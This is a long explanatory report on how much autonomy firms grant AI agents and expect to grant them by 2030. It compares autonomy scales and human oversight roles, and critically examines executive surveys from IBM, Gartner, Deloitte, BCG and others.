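# How much autonomy firms expect AI agents to have by 2030, and how to design the human role

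## What autonomy means for an AI agent, and what the human roles are

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools. Firms use agents for customer enquiries, programming, purchasing and bookkeeping. An agent's autonomy is how far it may go before a person looks at its work, and somebody has to decide this for each agent. Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines since the 1970s, and researchers have recently adapted the grading to AI agents. The names for the human roles ("in the loop", "on the loop", "in the lead") are less consistent, since different writers use the same name for quite different jobs.

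An AI agent chooses each step of a task based on the result of the last one. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for 1,200 steel brackets at €7 each, €8,400 in all. The agent reads it, finds the purchase order in the accounting system, and looks up the warehouse's delivery record, which shows only 1,100 brackets. A conventional script would stop there with an error message. The agent can instead look for a second delivery, write to the supplier, prepare a payment of €7,700 for the brackets that arrived, or hold the invoice. It needs a tool for each step, such as a mailbox, the accounting software, or a connection to the bank.

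Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, reviewed the research literature and found no widely accepted definition of "agent". Among AI developers, OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. Under the definition above, a chatbot that looks up one exchange rate is not an agent, and an agent need not learn from experience. Executives who answer surveys about "agents" may be using a different definition.

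### Capability, permission and autonomy

An AI agent's autonomy is how much of its work goes ahead without anyone requesting or approving it. It differs from capability, such as whether the agent can match an invoice to a delivery correctly, and from permission, such as whether it holds the password to the bank account.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. On this definition, developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, and a better model does not automatically increase it. They treat permission as part of "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which is lower when the agent has few tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background is their example of low agency and high autonomy. In accounts payable,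 the equivalent would be a nightly program that reads the ledger and flags mismatches but cannot pay anyone. An agent that holds the bank credentials and asks before every transfer has more agency and less autonomy. A firm that adopts a better model therefore still has to decide what the agent may access and when it must ask for approval.

Autonomy is harder to separate from capability when measuring it. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on test tasks with no help, then with a user who only approves or rejects, then with one who gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least help it needs to reach that rate determines its autonomy level. But an agent can fail the unaided round either because it is not good enough or because it is designed to wait for approval. Since the result reflects both capability and design, a firm that wants to know how much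 autonomy it has granted will learn more from its own permissions and approval rules.

Bounded autonomy is freedom to act without approval inside stated limits. The agent refuses anything outside them or passes it to a person. The firm might let the agent pay alone when it knows the supplier, the bank details have not changed, the documents agree and the sum is under €5,000. The bracket invoice fails two of those conditions, so the agent passes it to a person under a stated rule, which is called escalation. The delegation boundary separates the decisions the agent may take alone from those the firm keeps for a person. The firm writes a mandate that sets out the agent's goal, permitted actions, limits, escalation rules and responsible person.

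An agent has full autonomy when it can plan and act without anyone approving or deciding anything during the work, though someone may watch or stop it. The bank may still cap every transfer, so full autonomy doesn't imply unlimited permission. The two kinds of autonomy are hard to distinguish when an agent refuses whatever falls outside its limits. In practice, the difference depends on whether a person then decides what to do with the refused invoices.

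### From ten levels to five

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the wording that later authors usually reprint, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single recommendation at level 4. At level 5 it carries out the recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, and reports only if its program determines that it should at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

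The move from level 5 to level 6 matters most for anyone designing an approval step. If nobody opens the request about the brackets, an agent at level 5 won't pay the supplier, but an agent at level 6 will. An approval form that treats 48 hours without a response as a yes puts the agent at level 6, whatever the firm calls it.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens found a single scale of autonomy too coarse. Their 2000 paper divided the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and let each stage have its own level of autonomy. The firm can let the agent fetch the delivery record and compare quantities unsupervised, have it recommend what to pay, and leave the transfer to a clerk. Whether this agent is almost completely autonomous or hardly autonomous at all depends on the stage in question.

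Those scales mostly don't address who does the planning, which becomes a question once an agent can draw up its own plan. Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role it leaves to its user. They hold the model, the tools and the request constant across levels, so that only the role changes. Their example is a research task on the economic effects of generative AI, but the bracket invoice works just as well.

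At level 1 the user is an operator. A clerk works through the invoice herself and asks the agent to do parts of the work, such as reading a document or comparing it with the order. The agent may point out the 100 missing brackets and offer to draft an email, but it sends nothing until she tells it to. She does the planning and makes the judgement calls. Feng and colleagues think this suits high-stakes expert work, where mistakes are costly or could have legal consequences.

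At level 2, the human is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan for the day's invoices, and the clerk edits it. They divide the cases so that the agent does the matching and the clerk handles disputes with suppliers. Both can see the same record of progress. The clerk can rewrite the agent's message to the bracket supplier or take over the case, so the design has to let control pass back and forth.

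At level 3 she may no longer be able to take over. The agent plans and runs the batch, and uses her as a consultant on things it cannot find in the records, such as whether this supplier usually sends the rest a week later, or whether the purchasing department would rather pay in full and take a credit. She can answer, comment, pause the run and ask for changes, which the agent then makes. The interface therefore has to collect more than a yes or no.

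At level 4, the user has the narrower role of approver. The agent has already decided to pay €7,700 and asks for confirmation, where a level 3 agent might have asked what to do. It consults the user only when it is stuck, lacks a credential or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand what needs approval, such as any payment of €5,000 or more or any change of bank details. The agent does everything else on its own. Feng and colleagues consider this ideal for large volumes of lower-stakes decisions, but warn that disengaged users approve requests without checking them properly. Researchers call the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. The catch rate is the share of an agent's errors that a human reviewer finds and corrects.

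At level 5, which is full autonomy, the user is an observer. The agent pays the €7,700, requests a corrected invoice and logs what it did. The user can read the log and shut the agent down with an emergency switch, but cannot change individual payments. Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of full autonomy may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They think it may be justified in closed test environments and in work so complex that a person who steps in would add errors.

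Feng and colleagues placed the June 2025 versions of Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's Operator at level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. They also propose certificates in which an outside body would attest the highest level at which an agent may run. Because a level applies to a particular configuration, giving the agent a new tool or environment could void its certificate.

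The gap between levels 4 and 5 can also be smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money after a simple approval from its user poses similar risks to one that needs no approval. Their definition of "user" includes other agents, so a second agent that approves the first one's payments would satisfy level 4 with no person involved.

### In the loop, on the loop, in the lead

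The terms common in business describe the person's role, and they correspond only roughly to the five levels, which describe an agent's design.

| Role | What the person does | Place on the five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Must approve, correct or decide individual cases before the agent's action takes effect | Levels 1 to 4; at level 4, only for cases that trigger a request |
| Human on the loop | Watches the agent at work and can intervene, but the agent does not need approval | Level 5, and the payments at level 4 that need no approval, if someone watches them |
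| Human in the lead | Sets the agent's goals and limits, answers for the results and changes the mandate, without approving each case | No level of its own; matters most at levels 4 and 5 |

Even "in the loop" is used in different ways. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026), on software for urban planners, uses it for an AI that works alone and escalates exceptions and low-confidence cases. Red Hat, a software company, uses it for continuous collaboration in which people validate or correct the AI's work at key steps. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) looked at several systems that carry the label and concluded that it was a misnomer, because the human was in control and the AI supported her. They prefer "AI in the loop" for those systems. So the label could cover a clerk who sees only the invoices the AI escalates,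 one who checks every match, or one who does the job herself with some help from the AI. The table defines the term by timing, so a person is in the loop for an invoice if the money cannot leave until she has acted.

A person on the loop intervenes, if at all, while the agent is already acting. Sheridan and Verplank's veto window fits this role. So does Feng and colleagues' observer, an extreme case who can stop everything or nothing. A supervisor who can block one payment and let the rest run falls somewhere between their levels 4 and 5. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all practitioners agreed that human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One wanted to start with people in the loop and remove them gradually as confidence in the system grew. These expectations don't show how many firms have made the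 move.

"Human in the lead" came into circulation through a complaint that "human in the loop" does not inspire people. Its best-known promoter, Julie Sweet, chair and chief executive of the consulting firm Accenture, wants it to replace the older phrase. Business Chief's *Why Accenture CEO Julie Sweet Says AI Must be Human-Centric* quotes her telling an interviewer in Davos that "the future of AI and companies is human in the lead", and that the older narrative should go for that reason. Axios' *CEOs will become CQOs in the AI era, HAI senior fellow says* (2026) dates the event to 20 January 2026. She repeated the contrast in February at an AI summit in New Delhi, adding, according to The Indian Express' *Sustained availability of entry-level jobs must be ensured* (2026), that technology is simply a tool and leaders decide how to use it. The reporter for The New Indian Express' *Using AI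 as an engine for growth is the only path* interpreted the phrase as being about leaders' accountability. Accenture also uses the phrase on its website.

Morale is a fair reason to prefer one slogan to another, but it gives a designer little guidance on what to build. Accenture also sells advice on reorganising firms around AI, so it gains if the phrase catches on. The phrase has spread at least a little. Boomer (2026), in *Boomer's Blueprint*, a column for accountants, calls the human in the loop a "speed bump" and the human in the lead a "leadership model", which makes the complaint about delay rather than morale.

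The idea predates Sweet's campaign, and there is no evidence that she coined the phrase. Stanford HAI (2022), the university's institute for human-centred AI, held a conference on "AI in the loop", with humans remaining in charge. Salesforce, a business software company, has its own version, "a human at the helm".

People who use these slogans agree that a person should be in charge but disagree widely about how. In the city-planning software, which follows the "AI in the loop" model, the expert remains the primary actor with the AI as an aid, which is roughly level 1. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who spoke at the same Davos event as Sweet, described people defining the question and a fleet of agents then doing the work, which sounds more like level 4 or 5. "In the lead" could mean either, and it has no agreed technical definition. Red Hat sorts human involvement into ten classes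 without using the phrase. In its "human in command" class, a person directly supervises the AI, while in "human above the loop" a person sets policies, goals and boundaries but takes no part in operations.

The definition in the table is closest to that last class, but it also requires the person to answer for the results. The head of accounts payable who chose the €5,000 limit is in the lead, while the clerk who confirms the €7,700 is in the loop. One person can hold both roles in a small firm, but they are different jobs that require different information.

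A person can be formally in charge of an AI system without directing its work. *Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) uses the name "Minotaur" for arrangements in which an AI system directs how the work is done while people supervise, handle exceptions and remain formally accountable. One example is a chief risk officer in charge of a compliance system whose outputs largely determine which cases anyone investigates. The paper offers a conceptual framework and does not show how common the pattern is. In accounts payable, a manager might sign for the results every quarter but see only the invoices that the agent escalated. She leads the work only if she can also change which invoices the agent escalates.

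## What firms expect by 2030, and how far to trust it

Executives expect AI to make a large share of their firms' routine decisions by 2030, usually with people supervising it. IBM has the most specific forecast. In its early 2026 survey, chief executives expected AI to make 48% of operational decisions without human intervention by 2030, about twice the present share. The main forecasts in other surveys range from 25% to 80%, but they measure different things, and nearly every sponsor sells AI or advice on it. IBM also checked one of its earlier forecasts against what happened and found that the chief executives had been too optimistic.

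### IBM's 48%

IBM sells AI software and consulting, and its research arm, the IBM Institute for Business Value, surveys chief executives every year. For *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026), the institute and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 2,000 CEOs and equivalent senior leaders between February and April 2026. The respondents came from 33 geographies and 21 industries. Most led large organisations, and the median annual revenue or budget was $5.8 billion. They estimated that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention today and will make 48% by 2030. IBM's examples of such decisions are updating prices, allocating stock, rerouting shipments and making repairs after an IT incident.

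IBM has published the 48% forecast in two versions. In the study, it is a share of all operational decisions. The study adds that the decisions AI makes now are often in areas "where consistency and guardrails can be codified", meaning that the firm can write the rules down in advance. The press release, IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), applies that phrase to the forecast, so its 48% covers only decisions of this kind.

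The difference could be large. If a firm makes 1,000 operational decisions a day and can write rules for 400 of them, the study's wording implies that AI would make 480 decisions alone, more than the firm can write rules for. The press release's wording implies 192, or about 19% of the total. The study doesn't include the question that the CEOs answered, so it's unclear which version they had in mind. The narrower version is safer to quote, because a firm that hands over 48% of all its operational decisions will presumably hand over at least that share of the ones it can write rules for.

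The 25% for today is an estimate too. Chief executives probably don't have a tally of decisions, and their answers depend on what they count as one. If a retailer's software changes 50,000 prices overnight, its chief executive could count that as 50,000 decisions or one. IBM also asked about AI in general, so some of the 25% may come from pricing or stock-control software that firms were using long before AI agents.

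IBM expects people to design the decision logic, set the limits and step in only when an exception has material, ethical or strategic consequences. It would keep agents away from regulatory filings, material disclosures and sensitive legal judgements. It also cites an unpublished 2025 IBM survey of 1,000 executives, in which 65% were planning or carrying out "AI-led autonomy" in demand forecasting and 61% in inventory optimisation, so these may be the first areas where the share rises. The study also reports that 64% of CEOs are comfortable making major strategic decisions based on AI-generated input. This is not a forecast of autonomy, because the AI gives advice and the CEO still decides.

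### Other forecasts for 2028 to 2030

For *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), the consulting firm Deloitte surveyed 501 people in the United States, from senior managers up to the C-suite, between April and June 2026. It asked about agents specifically, and 61% of respondents expect most of the agents they use to be "generally autonomous (with humans acting as oversight)" within four years, or by mid-2030. Deloitte only included organisations that were at least piloting agents, and every respondent was involved in that work. The result reveals little about firms that are not yet piloting agents.

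Even in this group, 70% don't feel they can trust and govern agents, and only 5% call their business processes highly prepared for them. If the 61% and the 70% both refer to the whole sample, at least 31% of respondents expect most of their agents to be autonomous by 2030 but don't yet feel they can trust and govern them.

In July 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed over 700 chief information officers for *AI Will Touch All IT Work by 2030* (2025). They expected AI alone to do 25% of IT work by 2030 and people working with AI to do the other 75%, leaving none for people working without it. Between August and October 2025, Gartner surveyed 402 chief marketing officers for *Marketing Leaders Expect AI Automation of Marketing Work to Double by 2028* (2026). They expected automation of marketing work to rise from 16% in 2026 to 36% by 2028, so both figures were forecasts.

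The third group is 469 CEOs and other senior executives, whom Gartner surveyed over three quarters of 2025. According to Gartner's *80% of CEOs Say AI Will Force Operational Capability Overhauls* (2026), 27% expect their organisations to operate primarily without human intervention by the end of 2028, and 32% expect to use self-learning tools that assist human decisions. When surveyed, 54% said they automated only specific tasks, and 13% expect that still to be the case at the end of 2028.

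In the same survey, 8 in 10 of the executives thought "autonomous business" would be the dominant form by 2030, according to Gartner's *Chief Supply Chain Officers Must Shift to an Autonomous Business Mindset* (2026). Tech.co's *27% of CEOs Expect to Operate Without Human Intervention by 2028* explains that Gartner uses the term for a strategy in which self-learning software agents and "machine customers" make decisions and take action. A firm could follow that strategy and still have people approve many of the agents' actions. The 8 in 10 were also predicting how business in general would run, while the 27% were predicting how their own organisations would.

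The largest percentage comes from the consulting firm Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which announced in a press release that "250% more respondents" expect AI to have greater decision-making authority within three years. The underlying report, which BCG sponsored and wrote with *MIT Sloan Management Review*, is *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025). It draws on a spring 2025 survey of 2,102 respondents in 116 countries. Only 10% agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority now, and 35% agreed that they will have it in three years. That is a 250% increase, but it is also a rise of 25 percentage points, and nearly two-thirds of respondents did not agree that AI systems will have this authority even by 2028.

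In the survey, 14% of respondents agreed that AI systems work independently from humans now, and 39% agreed that they will in three years. For a similar statement, that AI systems work with ambiguous inputs, the shares were 37% and 57%. Ransbotham and colleagues later write of AI's decision-making authority itself growing by 250%, which their data can't show, because respondents who agreed that AI will have authority didn't say how much.

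Serverworks, a Japanese cloud services company, surveyed 260 IT engineers in Japan between 29 June and 5 July 2026, and their forecast was more modest. According to ITmedia's *ITエンジニアの8割超「AIは人間より優れた判断をする」と認める “でも任せられない”業務とは* (2026), 73.1% expect agents to carry out at least some work autonomously by 2030. This includes 45.4% who chose "some work", 17.7% who expect agents to do many tasks autonomously, and 10.0% who expect them to do most.

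Digitate, which develops AI tools, reports a similar total for North American enterprises. Nearly three-quarters of them expect to run "semi- or fully-autonomous" IT systems by 2030, and 45% say they already do, according to CFO Dive.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

Some of these percentages are shares of decisions or work, while others are shares of people who expect something. Even if a large share of people expect agents to have some autonomy, the amount they expect may be very small.

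| Survey | Share of what | Forecast | For when |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Institute for Business Value | Operational decisions | AI makes 48% without human intervention, up from 25% | 2030 |
| Gartner, chief information officers | IT work | AI does 25% alone | 2030 |
| Gartner, chief marketing officers | Marketing work | Automation rises to 36%, from 16% in 2026 | 2028 |
| Deloitte | Respondents, about their agents | 61% expect most agents to be generally autonomous, with human oversight | Mid-2030 |
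| Gartner, CEOs and other executives | Respondents, about their organisations | 27% expect to operate primarily without human intervention | End of 2028 |
| Ransbotham and colleagues | Respondents, about AI systems | 35% expect AI to have decision-making authority, against 10% who see it now | Spring 2028 |
| Serverworks, in ITmedia | Respondents, about agents' work | 73% expect agents to do at least some work autonomously, including 10% who expect most | 2030 |
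| Digitate, in CFO Dive | Enterprises | Nearly three-quarters expect semi- or fully autonomous IT systems | 2030 |

A hypothetical firm has three agents. One changes 9,900 prices a day without approval. The other two handle supplier payments and customer refunds, 50 cases a day each, and ask a person about every case. AI makes 99% of these decisions alone, yet only one agent in three is autonomous. The firm's chief executive could truthfully report 99% to IBM and tell Deloitte that most of her agents are not autonomous. She could also agree that AI has decision-making authority, but her answer would count the same in the total as one from the head of a firm that lets AI decide one trivial thing. If the price changes need no staff and the payments and refunds occupy twenty clerks, measuring by share of work would give yet another answer.

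Averaging the table's percentages would not produce a meaningful figure. To compare itself with IBM's 48%, a firm first has to list its own operational decisions and decide whether an overnight price change counts as one decision or thousands.

### Bounded or full autonomy

IBM's forecast describes bounded autonomy, since people set the limits and decide the serious exceptions. Deloitte's could describe bounded autonomy, if the people overseeing the agents decide the cases that the agents escalate, or full autonomy, if they only watch the agents and can stop them. Most of Deloitte's respondents probably had something closer to bounded autonomy in mind, because 75% agreed that human collaboration with agents creates more value than automation by agents alone.

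Gartner's phrase "AI alone" means that no human helps with the work, but it doesn't specify who sets the AI's limits. If AI alone did a quarter of IT work, that quarter could consist of password resets and routine updates that an agent completes under strict rules.

The 27% in Gartner's CEO survey sounds most like full autonomy across a whole organisation, though the word "primarily" still leaves room for people to decide exceptions. Gartner analyst Jennifer Carter made the idea sound less radical when she told CIO Dive that firms want workflows that "fundamentally, run themselves", and added that humans can manage them. CIO Dive also describes the 27% as executives who plan to use AI primarily without human intervention. That is a weaker claim than Gartner's, because a firm can run some AI without intervention while people run the rest of the business.

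Digitate's figure combines semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems, so it cannot support a forecast about either alone. Respondents to the BCG and Serverworks surveys could have meant bounded or full autonomy.

The numbers have been lower when researchers have asked specifically about full autonomy. Gartner's *Just 15% of IT Application Leaders Are Considering, Piloting, or Deploying* (2025) surveyed 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025 and found that only 15% were considering, piloting, or deploying fully autonomous agents, defined as agents that do not require human oversight. The consulting firm Protiviti also asked about full autonomy as a separate option, and the answers depended heavily on the respondent's seniority.

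### Leaders and their staff

Protiviti's *More Than 68% Percent of Organizations Expect to Have Integrated AI Agents* (2025) reports that 31% of board members and C-suite executives foresaw fully autonomous agents, compared with 17% of mid-level and operational staff. Even the executives were more likely to expect semi-autonomous agents, at 37%. Protiviti's *From Automation to Autonomy* includes the survey question, which asked how complex and autonomous the respondent's organisation envisions its agents being "in the future". The question gives no date, so the answers are not forecasts for 2030.

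The 14-percentage-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Protiviti's press release reports about 900 responses but does not give the size of the two groups. Even if only 100 respondents were board members or executives, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points. That calculation assumes random samples, which Protiviti does not claim to have. The gap may also reflect something other than seniority, such as a different mix of industries in the two groups.

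The label "operational staff" is also misleading. Protiviti describes its respondents as board members, executives, vice presidents, directors and managers, so they may have included no clerks or junior engineers. Its website gives 16% for the lower group, which it calls "mid-level leaders". The website also describes 23% of organisations as having already integrated agents, while the press release describes the same 23% as within six months of doing so, which is more than a rounding difference.

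Protiviti suggests that the less senior group may be more cautious because it is closer to operational risks and the difficulties of implementation. That is plausible, but Protiviti asked what the organisation envisions, and executives may know of plans their managers haven't heard about. Protiviti would need to have questioned both groups in the same firms, and gone back later, to find out which was more accurate.

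A survey about IT operations also shows this gap. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that technical specialists, who deploy and run the systems, favour supervision more than business and IT leaders do. Fewer of the specialists expect autonomous IT to become their company's operating model. The specialists, who work with the company's data every day, also rate it lower than their leaders do. These findings fit Protiviti's explanation better than the one about secret plans. However, the leaders worry more than the specialists about security and compliance.

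Most of the forecasts for 2030 come from senior people. If specialists are right about the obstacles, these senior people predict too much autonomy or predict it too soon. Most of the Japanese engineers in the Serverworks survey expect agents to do at most some work autonomously. Their answers may be a better guide to IT departments than the CEOs' forecasts, but the survey covered only 260 people in one country.

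### How an earlier forecast turned out

IBM's CEO surveys show that an earlier forecast about AI was too optimistic. In 2024, nearly half of the CEOs surveyed expected advanced AI to be mainly driving growth by 2026. In the 2026 survey, only 10% said that it was. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the 2026 respondents expect AI to be mainly driving growth by 2030.

The comparison is rough, partly because IBM defined "advanced AI" as generative AI in 2024 and as agentic AI in 2026. A CEO who predicted growth from generative AI may have been right about that and still have had no growth from agents two years later. IBM also labels the answers in its chart as the primary objective of AI investments, so they may show what firms wanted from AI more than what it achieved. Finally, the comparison covers only growth, and a firm could let agents make half its operational decisions purely to cut costs.

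It would therefore be a mistake to scale down the 48% forecast by the size of the earlier miss. The earlier result was about a fifth of what the CEOs had expected, and a fifth of 48% is roughly 10%, well below the 25% that they say AI handles already. The record does justify doubt about the date, because CEOs expected a change within two years that, by IBM's measure, has mostly not happened, and they now predict a larger one within four.

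The sponsors also have an interest in these predictions. IBM, Deloitte and BCG all advise firms on reorganising around AI, and a forecast that autonomy is coming soon helps sell that advice. A finding that firms are badly prepared for it, such as Deloitte's 5%, also helps sell it, so the gloomier results are not automatically more trustworthy. But chief executives have some power to make their forecasts come true. A CEO who tells IBM that AI will make 48% of the decisions may be describing a plan she is about to fund.

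### Capability and permission

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are a partial check on what executives expect firms to let it do. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. METR later issued a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

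A firm would rarely accept an agent that fails half the time. METR also calculates a horizon at 80% success, which is shorter because models fail more often as tasks get longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute found in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this 80% horizon has been doubling about every four months. Even at 80% success, an agent would get 20 of every 100 payments wrong. But models do better on tasks well inside their horizon, and a clerk needs only minutes to handle an invoice like the one for the steel brackets. Most of the decisions on IBM's list are also short. Longer horizons will matter more for projects that take a person days than for price changes or stock allocation.

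Specialists in forecasting AI expect the most general abilities to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record of prediction) said 2047. Firms don't need AI that general to automate stock allocation, so the panel's dates are compatible with IBM's 48%. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the experts have been too pessimistic about what AI can do, even though IBM's CEOs overestimated what their firms would get from it.

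Better models alone would not close that gap, because firms withhold permission for reasons other than ability. In the Serverworks survey, 81.1% of the engineers said that agents make better judgements than people in at least some situations. Yet only 6.5% would accept full autonomy in responding to incidents and 8.8% in releasing software to live systems, compared with 27.3% for technical research and 25.4% for analysing logs. A mistake in a research summary wastes an hour of someone's time, whereas a bad release can take down the service for every customer. But IBM lists automated incident repair among the decisions that AI already often makes without people. The engineers and the CEOs may be thinking of different incidents, since restarting a crashed program is much safer than rebuilding a database.

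Firms also need to know what their agents are doing. Of the companies in Help Net Security's report, 77% hesitate to let AI make an operational decision without human approval, and 51% lack enough oversight of how well their agents perform. Only 17% have a unified view across networks, applications, devices and cloud systems. An agent that diagnoses a fault from incomplete data can go wrong even with a good model, and a firm that cannot see those errors has good reason to keep requiring human approval. Trust is especially low for core work. In a July 2025 survey of 603 leaders, only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run core business processes autonomously (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents*). The automation company Workato and Amazon Web Services sponsored the survey.

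Firms can also allow agents to do more than they are capable of. When Gartner published its forecast in November 2025 that AI alone would do a quarter of IT work, it warned that AI agents were not yet ready. Firms were adopting them anyway. Ransbotham and colleagues found that software vendors were adding agents to products that firms already used, so some firms were using agents before they had decided what to let them do.

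## How much autonomy firms grant today

Many large firms already let AI carry out narrow tasks without anyone's approval, but few let agents make decisions alone across several parts of the business. The share of firms or managers reporting some autonomy in 2026 ranges from 10% to about two-thirds across surveys, mostly because the sponsors asked different people about different things. Usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are more direct evidence, although they come from a single vendor and mostly concern programming. The records show that users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience.

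### Four results that can all be true

The IT services company TCS (2026) surveyed 1,333 senior business and technology leaders in 25 countries, at organisations with annual revenues of $500 million or more. It found that 10% of enterprises let agents act on decisions without a person's approval "across multiple functions or business areas". The press release headline shortens this to "just 10% let AI act without human oversight", which is a different claim. The 10% excludes firms that let an agent act alone in only one department, and may include firms where people still monitor the agents.

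Riverbed, which sells network-monitoring software, ran the survey of IT operations in which 77% said their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. A firm can hesitate to allow this and still do so. Riverbed also asked about actual practice, but news reports of the answer differ. Help Net Security reports that these companies have automated 19% of their IT operations, whereas *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026) reports that one in five organisations runs automated IT operations. The first figure is a share of operations, and the second is a share of organisations.

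The consulting firm Avanade got much higher figures from 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with revenues above $500 million. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* reports that more than half said the AI their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or can finish whole processes with no human approval. The share was 59% for chatbots and virtual agents, 54% for standalone generative tools, and 56% each for predictive analytics, language processing and robotic process automation. The figure for robotic process automation is oddly low, because this software repeats a fixed sequence of clicks and keystrokes, and firms buy it so that nobody has to check every step. The five figures are also very close for such different tools. Many respondents may have given a general impression of their team's AI instead of judging each tool separately.

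Kyndryl, another IT services company, surveyed 1,100 business and technology leaders in eight countries in March and April 2026. Two-thirds said they had given AI autonomous read and write access to their core systems, CIO Dive reports. That access doesn't determine which decisions the AI can make. For example, an agent might enter a payment in the accounting system that a clerk must release before it can leave the bank. Only a quarter of the leaders completely trust their AI systems, so many granted this access despite some doubts.

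A single firm could fit all four results. Suppose its accounts-payable agent can pay matching invoices under €5,000 on its own, but people approve everything AI proposes elsewhere, including in IT.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Result | Would this firm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | Agents execute decisions without approval across multiple functions | 10% | No, because only one function does this |
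| Riverbed, in Help Net Security | The organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without approval | 77% | Probably, given its caution in IT |
| Avanade, in Help Net Security | The team's AI acts within rules without routine review, or finishes processes unapproved | 54% to 59% | Yes, if the head of accounts payable answers |
| Kyndryl, in CIO Dive | AI has autonomous read and write access to core systems | Two-thirds | Yes, if the agent records payments in the ledger itself |

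TCS's figure is the best of these for judging how far autonomy has spread within firms. Avanade's is more useful for judging how many teams have some AI that works without approval, though some of that AI is older automation rather than agents. None of the four sponsors measured what share of a firm's decisions AI makes.

### Narrow tasks and general authority

People are much more willing to accept autonomy when a survey asks about a small, specific task. *Balancing trust and control to unlock AI-powered networking* (Nispel, 2026) reports that 89% of leaders would let agents carry out certain narrowly defined network tasks unsupervised, but only 10% would let them make decisions with full autonomy. Nispel works for Extreme Networks, which sells network equipment. His figures for returns on investment match those in the company's *State of AI for Networking 2026* (2026), a survey of 200 technology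 executives, so the 89% and the 10% probably come from that survey too. If so, nearly eight in ten of these executives favour some autonomy but oppose full autonomy, and could be reported as either supporting or opposing autonomy.

In a survey of 1,396 people by Cisco (2026), a large seller of network equipment, 80% were "on board" for high or full AI autonomy on live networks, and 24% endorsed full autonomy with no human oversight. Respondents also wanted approval gates and the ability to override the AI, so some of what Cisco calls high autonomy probably includes a person who approves certain actions.

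Ivanti, which sells IT management software, surveyed 1,500 IT professionals in six countries. 52% said AI autonomously adjusts performance settings, 50% that it isolates risky devices, 47% that it restarts services and 46% that it applies patches or fixes (Help Net Security, *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*, 2026). Yet 55% would never rely on AI without human review for high-severity incidents. These answers are consistent because restarting a crashed service is usually much less serious than a high-severity incident.

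Ivanti's results are harder to reconcile with those of the security company Darktrace. It asked security professionals to rate the autonomy of AI in their security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. Only 14% said AI could act independently, including taking some remediation actions, and 70% said it could act with human approval. Yet half of Ivanti's respondents say their AI already isolates risky devices, a typical remediation action that cuts them off from the network. Part of the gap may come from asking for a single rating. Someone who has to choose one level for the whole centre may pick "with human approval" because most actions need it, even if AI can isolate a laptop alone. Ivanti also surveyed IT staff more broadly, and they may see automation that security analysts would not count as part of their own operation.

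Seniority makes a smaller difference here. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives reported high autonomy, compared with 14% of all respondents. Executives may overestimate what AI does on its own, as Darktrace suggests. The surveys of what leaders and their staff expect showed a gap in the same direction.

Other sponsors have tried to measure how much agents do under supervision. Genpact, which runs business processes for other companies, and HFS Research surveyed 545 senior executives and found that nearly 80% of organisations run agents in supervised modes, according to Digital Terminal's *92% of Executives Say Agentic AI Will Transform Business Operations*. People in these organisations keep final approval over most actions, but agents may take the rest alone. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that a human verifies 69% of decisions made by AI agents. That verification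 could come before or after the agent acts, and a clerk who checks a payment a week after it leaves is not in the loop. In the Dynatrace survey, 45% cited difficulty defining when agents should act autonomously and when they need approval.

### Rules that firms have and rules they apply

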